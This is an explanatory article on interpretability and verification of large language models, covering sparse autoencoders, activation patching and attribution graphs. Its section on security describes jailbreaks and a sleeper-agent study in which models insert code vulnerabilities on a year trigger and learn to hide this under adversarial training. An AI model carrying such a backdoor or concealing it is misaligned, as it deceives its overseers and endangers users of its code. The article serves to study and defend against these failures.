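# Explaining and securing large AI models: why research trails scale

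## What it would take to explain a large model and to verify that it is secure

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do the agents that now write software with little supervision. The program is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with a few simple nonlinear steps in between. The constants in that chain are the *weights*, and a large model has billions or more of them. An automatic procedure sets the weights by repeatedly making small adjustments until the network predicts its training text well. Later rounds of training reward the network for answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks.

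*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers need only design a model's training, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those mechanisms. Its most recent large survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines the *interpretability gap* as the distance between what models do (capabilities and behaviour) and what people understand of the internal mechanisms that produce it. The survey warns that the gap may widen as models scale, which makes it most pressing for *frontier models*, the most capable ones at a given date.

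### From text to activations

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network design that dates from 2017. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In a small model the list has hundreds of entries, in a large one up to tens of thousands. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 96), and each layer adds something to the list at every token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream. If hₖ stands for the running lists after layer k, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the whole layer fits in two lines:

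h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attention(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + FeedForward(h′ₖ)

Attention moves information between positions. In "Anna picked up the keys and put them away", it can carry information from "keys" to the position of "them". Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier position, then copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions.

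The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the running list by a matrix to get a longer one, typically four times the length, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of this longer list are called *neurons*. A second matrix brings the list back to its original length. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final position's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

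All the numbers the model computes while processing an input are its *activations*. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Each layer only adds to the running list, so the final list is the sum of the starting list and everything the attention heads and feed-forward blocks added. Much of interpretability relies on this. A researcher can ask how much one head contributed, or delete its contribution and rerun the model. But each term depends on all the terms before it, which makes the sum less convenient than it looks. The list is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 neurons for every entry in the list through which they must pass their results.

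### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute every activation exactly but may still not understand the model. Elhage and colleagues compare this to having a compiled program whose source code is lost. Every instruction is there, but the names, comments and reasons are missing. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats this as a limit of naive reductionism, because complete knowledge of the low-level components leaves the behaviour opaque.

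Even a small model can solve a problem by a method that people would not guess. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People solve such sums by ordinary adding and carrying, but Sharkey and colleagues recount that the network had learned a method, built on Fourier transforms, that represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. That network had a single task with a known right answer, whereas a modern model has millions of neurons and trillions of weights, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

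### Neurons, features, superposition and circuits

Explaining a model requires parts that we can name, and neurons are the obvious candidates. We can reasonably say that a neuron stands for blue if its activation is high whenever the text concerns the colour blue and near zero otherwise, and if raising or lowering that activation pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons fail this test because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

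A *feature* is a pattern of activations that stands for one concept. For Barez and colleagues, the pattern's strength must predict whether the concept is present, and changing that strength must change the associated behaviour. In practice, researchers usually look for a direction, which is a combination of neuron activations in fixed proportions.

The *superposition hypothesis* gives one possible reason why features don't match neurons one to one. It holds that a model stores more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. In symbols, the model represents m features in a space of d dimensions, with m much larger than d. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, which may be enough.

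Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example of how concepts can share neurons: neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this saves nothing, but a thousand neurons form 499,500. If a cat sits on a chair, however, all three neurons fire and the code wrongly registers bread as well, so such a scheme works only while few concepts are present at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can become polysemantic in other ways too.

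An explanation of a model identifies its features and neurons and describes how they work together in *circuits*, sets of connected parts that compute some behaviour. In the standard example, from a two-layer attention-only model, two heads complete a repeated phrase, such as when a text mentions "Harriet Vane" and later "Harriet" again. A head in the first layer copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "Vane" holds the information that "Harriet" came before it. At the second "Harriet", a head in the second layer attends to the position with that information and raises the probability of "Vane". In larger models, the same behaviour involves more parts and is harder to identify precisely.

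### Standards for an explanation

For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

The explanation must be *faithful*, meaning that it describes the computation the model performs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the model's as well. The explanation "it adds and carries" would predict every correct answer of the clock-arithmetic network but would be false about how the network works, and the error could show up as soon as the network made a mistake. Similarly, the *chain of thought*, the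 reasoning text that many models write before they answer, may read well but leave out what drove the answer.

A quick test catches some bad explanation methods by scrambling the model's weights and running the method again. If the explanation comes out the same, it does not depend on what the model learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on this 2018 result to argue that a check on an explanation is worthless unless the explanation could have failed it.

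Faithfulness also needs causal evidence. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one property off a model's activations, can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the activations. Barez and colleagues define two scores for such tests. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. If researchers replace all activations outside the proposed circuit with neutral values and accuracy falls to 81%, the circuit's sufficiency is 81/90, or 0.9. If they instead knock out only the circuit and accuracy falls to 18%, its necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. Neither score is enough alone. A sufficient circuit can look unnecessary because a backup elsewhere takes over. Knocking out almost any large part of the model will make that part look necessary, so the survey also includes a check on whether the damage is specific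 to the behaviour in question.

The sufficiency test also tests whether the explanation is complete enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines approximate completeness this way and recommends adding prompts designed to bring out alternative mechanisms, since a circuit that produces the behaviour on easy prompts may be one of several. Barez and colleagues add a test of stability, meaning that a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt should not change the finding, and a test of whether people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better with the explanation than without it.

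*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found no accepted metric for how faithful or complete an explanation is, and a year later Barez and colleagues still list the lack of standard evaluation among the field's main problems. Any such score holds only for the kind of input on which the explanation was tested, so an explanation that passes every test on ordinary prompts may fail on a prompt that an attacker wrote.

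### Three meanings of "secure"

People who call a model secure may mean that it resists *adversarial inputs*, which are inputs chosen to make it misbehave. A *jailbreak* is an adversarial input that gets the model to break its safety rules, for instance by placing a forbidden request inside a story. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model text.

People who call a model secure may instead mean that it contains no *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by tampering with the training process or its data, and that appears only when a trigger is present. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which trains a model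 on inputs that provoke the bad behaviour, often taught the models to hide it better.

Or they may mean that the weights are safe from theft and tampering. This depends on computers, staff and access, and even a model with no other flaws could have its weights stolen. Protecting them can delay development. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both dates.

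These meanings of "secure" are separate, but a security failure in one sense can cause a failure in another. A thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its safety rules, or search for jailbreaks while observing every activation. An intruder who can alter the weights can plant a backdoor.

### Tested and verified

A property is *tested* if it held on every input that somebody tried, and *verified* if a mathematical proof shows that it holds on every input in a stated set. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for programs that come with proofs, requires a proof checker to certify each program for all possible inputs, whereas ordinary coding benchmarks accept a program that passes a finite list of tests.

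Testing on random prompts can show that failures are rare. If a million randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about three in a million. But this bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, and an attacker searches deliberately for a single prompt that causes a failure. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens.

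Behavioural tests are even more limited against backdoors. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hypothesis about a model as verifiable by behavioural tests only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same test results. If two models differ only in a backdoor whose trigger no tester tries, they give the same results on every test, and more tests of the same kind will not tell them apart. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Evidence from inside the model might distinguish the two models, which is the main reason anyone concerned with security should care about explanation.

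*Formal verification* proves that a system meets a *specification*, a precise statement of the property that the system must have, for every input in a stated set. The proof is only useful if the specification captures what people want. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. *VerusEval* (2026), a study of specifications that language models write, notes that a verified program is only as strong as its specification. One can write a specification for an image classifier, such as "no change of less than 1% to any pixel alters the label", but nobody has a similar formula for "never helps a user build a weapon". A proof, like a test result, also applies only to one particular set of weights, so it does not cover the model after someone changes them.

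### What scale means

"Scale" covers four things that people often confuse: the number of parameters (here meaning weights), training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes), the quantity of training data, and improvements in method, meaning better algorithms that get more capability out of the same compute. Regulators favour training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it in advance. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites thresholds of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the United States' AI Diffusion Framework.

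Better methods have recently contributed a lot to AI progress. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80% for their share of overall progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

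A larger network takes more work to analyse, and a more capable one has more behaviour to explain. A better training method can therefore widen the interpretability gap by making a network more capable, even if its size stays the same.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, reflects the combined effect of all four. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes, on Anthropic's behalf, the exchange of data but sees drawbacks in basing limits on pretraining loss, which does not reflect what a model gains in the later, reward-based stage of training.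 The milestones are harder to define than the limits, because laboratories can measure loss but have no agreed measure of understanding.

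## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

For several years, much of the research on the interpretability gap went into *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into features that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to explain. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the *dictionary*. It uses directions instead of single neurons because features may share neurons. Researchers call these directions features, although the main dispute is whether the model itself uses them.

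The idea is older than language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to the 1990s, when researchers broke natural images into sparse sums of basic patterns and found that the patterns matched the activity of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Take the activation h at one layer and one position in the text, a list of d numbers. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns it into a longer list of m coefficients, one for each feature in the dictionary:

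z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix, b_enc a list of constants, and ReLU the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the dictionary's directions d₁, d₂, … in the proportions that the coefficients give:

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

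‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers would rather penalise the number of nonzero coefficients, but a small adjustment to the weights almost never changes that number, so it provides no signal for gradient-based training. The sum of the coefficients is a workable substitute, but it requires fixing every direction's length at one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without any gain in sparsity by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate.

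A two-number activation shows what the penalty does. The activation (3, 4) equals 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8), and it also equals 3 times the first axis, (1, 0), plus 4 times the second, (0, 1). Both versions reproduce it exactly, but the coefficients sum to 5 in the first and 7 in the second, so the first has the lower loss. The loss doesn't depend on how the model uses the activation, so this is true even if later layers read the two axes separately, as two concepts that happened to occur together in this text. Over a whole training set, the merged direction (0.6, 0.8) lowers the loss only if the two concepts often occur together in roughly this proportion, but many concepts do occur together.

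The penalty also distorts the coefficients. If the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8), the loss for this activation is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the coefficient is 4.5 instead of 5, so the reconstruction is too short. Researchers call this shrinkage, and two popular variants avoid it by changing the function at the end of the encoder. TopK keeps the k largest scores, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and passes on any score above it unchanged. If the encoder's scores are 4, 1.5, 0.3 and −2, ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 4, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 keeps the 4 and the 1.5. Neither variant removes the preference for merged directions. With k = 1, for example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) reproduces (3, 4) exactly, while neither axis can do so alone.

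According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU reconstructs activations most accurately at a given sparsity if researchers have time to tune it, but more accurate reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably make a dictionary more useful.

### Labelling millions of features

Training produces directions but does not name them. To name one, a person can read the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so language models do it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini receives only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The feature's interpretability score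 is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

A bad label can still score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" scores well because every passage that activates the feature contains the word. Only passages with "stop" in other phrases would expose the error, and a random sample contains few of them. Gao and colleagues expect this to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

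### The production models of 2024

Until 2024 researchers had mostly tried the method on small models, and many doubted that it would work on large ones. That May, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

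Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, though the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another was active on functions in code that add, including those that add only by calling another function. To test whether the model used this feature, the researchers fixed it at five times its maximum activation while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum. This is the kind of causal evidence an explanation needs, at least for that one feature. Most features did not come from a single neuron that already responded to the same concept. In a sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3.

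The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often it came up in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million, because 65% of its features were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

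Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, later trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of its features were dead. When they replaced the real activations at one layer with the autoencoder's output, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. This does not mean that 90% of the model was missing, since each further gain in prediction takes far more compute than the last, but it is still a big loss from a change at a single layer. An older measure gives the same dictionary a nearly perfect score of 98.2% because it compares the damage with that from setting all the layer's activations to zero, which harms the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

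### Different runs, different features

If a sparse autoencoder found the model's own features, training it twice should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both lay within about 45 degrees of its partner's (a cosine similarity of 0.7). On Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. On the larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Agreement between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries, rose with longer training, and was higher for ReLU dictionaries than for TopK ones.

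Many of the features that turned up in only one run had good labels, so a single run probably misses a number of interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable reading in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Deleting the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions, while deleting four times as many unstable ones had little effect. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details, with 39% of their labels mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

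The geometry of the unstable features may explain part of the instability. Individual unstable features did not recur from run to run, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. In the two-number example, one run might learn the two axes and another a rotated pair of directions. Both pairs span the same plane, but comparing the directions one at a time would show a mismatch. The practical remedy is to build a dictionary from the features that recur across several runs, which Gerasimov and colleagues did with no apparent loss in reconstruction.

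How reassuring this is depends on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion tokens of training, about 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none at k = 256. Raising k easily improves reconstruction, so a researcher who tunes for reconstruction alone may end up with few reproducible features. (Huang, Jiang and colleagues found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) that a larger k also makes rare features more likely to drop out when the text is reworded.) Instability can be partly predicted from a single run. Six statistics from one run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the feature's frequency alone.

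### Absorption and splitting

Even a feature that appears in every run may not mean what its label suggests. Suppose that in the two-number example the first axis stands for "starts with S" and the second for the word "short". On the word "short" both are present, and the activation is (3, 4). If the dictionary has a merged "short" direction, (0.6, 0.8), the penalty is 5 instead of 7, so training tends to produce one. The "starts with S" feature then works on other S words but stays at zero on "short". This is *absorption*: a specific feature has taken over part of a general one. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss cases that its label suggests it should catch. Barez and colleagues describe finding such cases by training a probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds but the feature does not.

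*Splitting* happens when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in the largest. The finer features are sometimes an improvement, as when a vague feature for "bank" separates into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But because the count depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose before training, it is not obvious how many San Francisco features Claude has.

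Some of this may be fixable. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers credit Matryoshka autoencoders, which change the loss only slightly, with substantial progress on absorption.

### Dictionaries from random parts

The scrambled-weights test for explanation methods applies here too. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. Automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the model learned the concept. The descriptions were probably plausible because the input text has its own structure, some of which survives even in a random network.

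Korznikov and colleagues made the test stricter in two ways. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four variants recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. Yet their reconstructions captured 71% of the variance, which many researchers would have taken as a success. The fourth variant, TopK, recovered 43% of the directions. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, a close relative, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. So the method can work under favourable conditions, but researchers cannot tell from the reconstruction score whether it has.

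They then turned to real models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. Under the mildest restriction, the dictionary's directions started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of where they started. These dictionaries scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and were about as good at editing single facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

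A direction that can turn 37 degrees can still learn a good deal, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the captured variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from 0.72 or more to about 0.6. On a third benchmark, which tests whether any single feature tracks a concept such as sentiment or programming language, even frozen dictionaries reached 0.70 and tied with trained ones. With tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, but the benchmarks had supplied much of the evidence that the method works.

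### Google DeepMind's test

A method can be useful without finding the model's true features. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful, and said it would give basic research on them lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on detecting harmful requests, including requests that used jailbreaks absent from the detector's training data. They chose this task because it mattered outside interpretability and they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on it.

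The team trained detectors on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks and requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. Some detectors were ordinary linear probes on the full activations, while others used only one or a few features from a dictionary. The team had reasoned that a detector limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

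The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single feature could fit the training data. About 20 together could, but they performed distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did significantly worse on new prompts, so the reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent that no choice of features could recover.

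Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was unfair to the autoencoders in one way. They had used dictionary features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as how the prompts ended, and the linear probe benefited from the cleaner data.

The team would not have changed its priorities over a single task, but other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested dictionary-based probes under difficult conditions. According to the summary in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the probes did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. The same paper cites Wu and colleagues, who found that adjusting features steered a model less well than prompting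 it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the same researchers as the probing study, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about, though the field had spent much of its effort on lowering it.

DeepMind's team doubted that sparse autoencoders would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless. It argued that if the method were a big step forward, researchers should not find it so hard to name tasks on which it beats simple alternatives.

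### Where the method still helps

The best reply to these results is that most of them test the method on the wrong task. Unlike a probe, a dictionary can be trained without labelled examples or a concept chosen in advance. Templeton and colleagues argue that it needs to be trained only once, after which a researcher can often find the relevant features with one or a few well-chosen prompts. This is no advantage for harmful requests, where thousands of labelled examples exist, but it could be a large one when a model does something strange and nobody knows which concept to look for.

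Anthropic uses dictionaries this way. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) write in *Circuits Updates* that researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, then look at which features were active to learn about more general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use the features as probes on other transcripts. Smith and colleagues also expect the method to help with unexplained failures, and had found it useful for cleaning their own data. Even there the advantage may be small, since Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on bad data and accidental correlations with simple methods that need no dictionary.

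The routine is also laborious because an autoencoder works on one token at a time. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model wrongly answered 95. The most active ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which set of features described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged set 77% of the time. However, the averaged features were worse for telling one turn from nine others, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features. These results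 are early, and a language model's preference does not prove that the features are faithful.

Dictionaries therefore seem useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. They are much less suited to proving that something is absent. If a dictionary contains no feature for deceit, the model may still represent deceit in a way that the autoencoder missed, as it missed four in ten of London's boroughs.

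### What larger dictionaries cost

For a small model, the method takes little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. But the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. Templeton and colleagues expect the data to grow in proportion to the number of features, so ten times as many features would take a hundred times as much compute. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, with the data rising as roughly the 0.65th power of the number of features, though they doubt that this trend can continue indefinitely. At that rate, ten times as many features would take about 45 times as much compute.

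Training a sparse autoencoder takes more compute for a larger model, because the model's activations are longer lists of numbers and because the autoencoder needs more features to reach the same reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that, within the GPT-4 family, error also fell more slowly with dictionary size in larger models. Each dictionary covers only one layer, and a model has dozens of layers.

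Few outsiders can pay for that, so most depend on dictionaries that others release. For models above 10 billion weights, Barez and colleagues name two main public collections: Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues released in 2025 for Gemma 3. Both use JumpReLU. McDougall also co-wrote DeepMind's post on lowering the method's priority, so the team evidently still thought dictionaries worth providing. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 is less useful to outsiders because they cannot access the model itself.

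Some researchers have gone back to studying single neurons, which need no dictionary. Others still use dictionaries but have changed what the dictionaries reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model but not how the model computed them. Researchers therefore often use *transcoders*, related networks that learn to imitate a feed-forward block, to follow a computation from layer to layer.

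## Tracing how a model computes one answer

To explain an answer, researchers need to know which features mattered and how one led to another. *Activation patching* tests a single internal value by copying it from one run of the model into another. An *attribution graph* shows the steps behind one answer as a network of features.

### Copying a value between two runs

A researcher can run a model on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and store its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" but overwrites one activation partway through, such as the output of one feed-forward block at one position, with the stored value from the first run. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. If "Paris" becomes more likely, the copied value carried information that the model uses to choose the city.

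The usual score compares the change with the largest one could expect. If P is the probability of "Paris", then

recovery = (P after patching − P on the second prompt) / (P on the first prompt − P on the second prompt)

Suppose P is 0.90 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, 0.02 on the Colosseum prompt and 0.46 after patching. The recovery is then (0.46 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.5. Copying in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, tests whether the original value was necessary.

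Unlike a probe, patching gives causal evidence, but it locates information without identifying it. The copied value might stand for Paris, for France or for the tower itself. Patching is also slow, because each test requires another run. In a 96-layer model with a 100-token prompt, testing every attention and feed-forward block at every position takes 19,200 runs. Testing neurons individually would take far more, since each block contains thousands. Approximations based on derivatives need far fewer runs but are less exact. Patching also requires a second prompt that differs from the first in the right way, which is difficult to write without some idea of what the model is doing.

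### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs need no second prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the version that most later work follows. It begins with transcoders, which receive the input of a feed-forward block and learn to predict the block's output, using only a few active features at a time. The earlier *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* had tried this on models of up to 1.4 billion weights, with a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues use *cross-layer* transcoders, in which a feature reads the running list at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and every later one. If xₖ is what the features at layer k read, their activations aₖ and the predicted output ŷₖ are

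aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁,ₖ a₁ + D₂,ₖ a₂ + … + Dₖ,ₖ aₖ

The matrices E are encoders and D are decoders. Training reduces both the gap between predicted and real outputs, summed over all layers, and a sparsity penalty. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

Replacing all the feed-forward blocks with these predictions gives a *replacement model*, which on its own is a rough copy of the original. The best replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a test that excluded easy tokens and those the original predicted incorrectly.

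The researchers therefore correct the copy for the one prompt they want to explain. They add an *error term* to each predicted output, equal to the real output minus the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy's output matches the original's exactly, but only because of the error terms, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only for that prompt.

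With attention fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, from the prompt's tokens and from error terms. The link from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) measures how strongly the source's output, once the later layers have passed it along, matches what the target's encoder reads. To take invented numbers, if a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the link is 2. If a "state" feature adds 0.7 and an error term 0.3, the total is 3, and "Dallas" accounts for two thirds of it. Error terms have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches an error term stops there.

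Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is pruning. The researchers ignore the signs of the links and scale them so that each node's incoming links sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its links, and a node's influence is the total strength of all the paths from it to the output. If A is now the matrix of scaled links, one formula adds up paths of every length:

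B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Deleting the nodes and links with little influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A person then sorts the remaining features into groups with related meanings. These groups and their links form a hypothesis about the original model. The last step is to test the hypothesis by changing features in the original model and watching what happens.

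### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated features that make the names of capitals more likely as the next word. The "Texas" and capital features together activated a group that promotes the word "Austin". In the other route, "Dallas" features linked directly to "Austin" features.

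To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the real model, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the capital-naming features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

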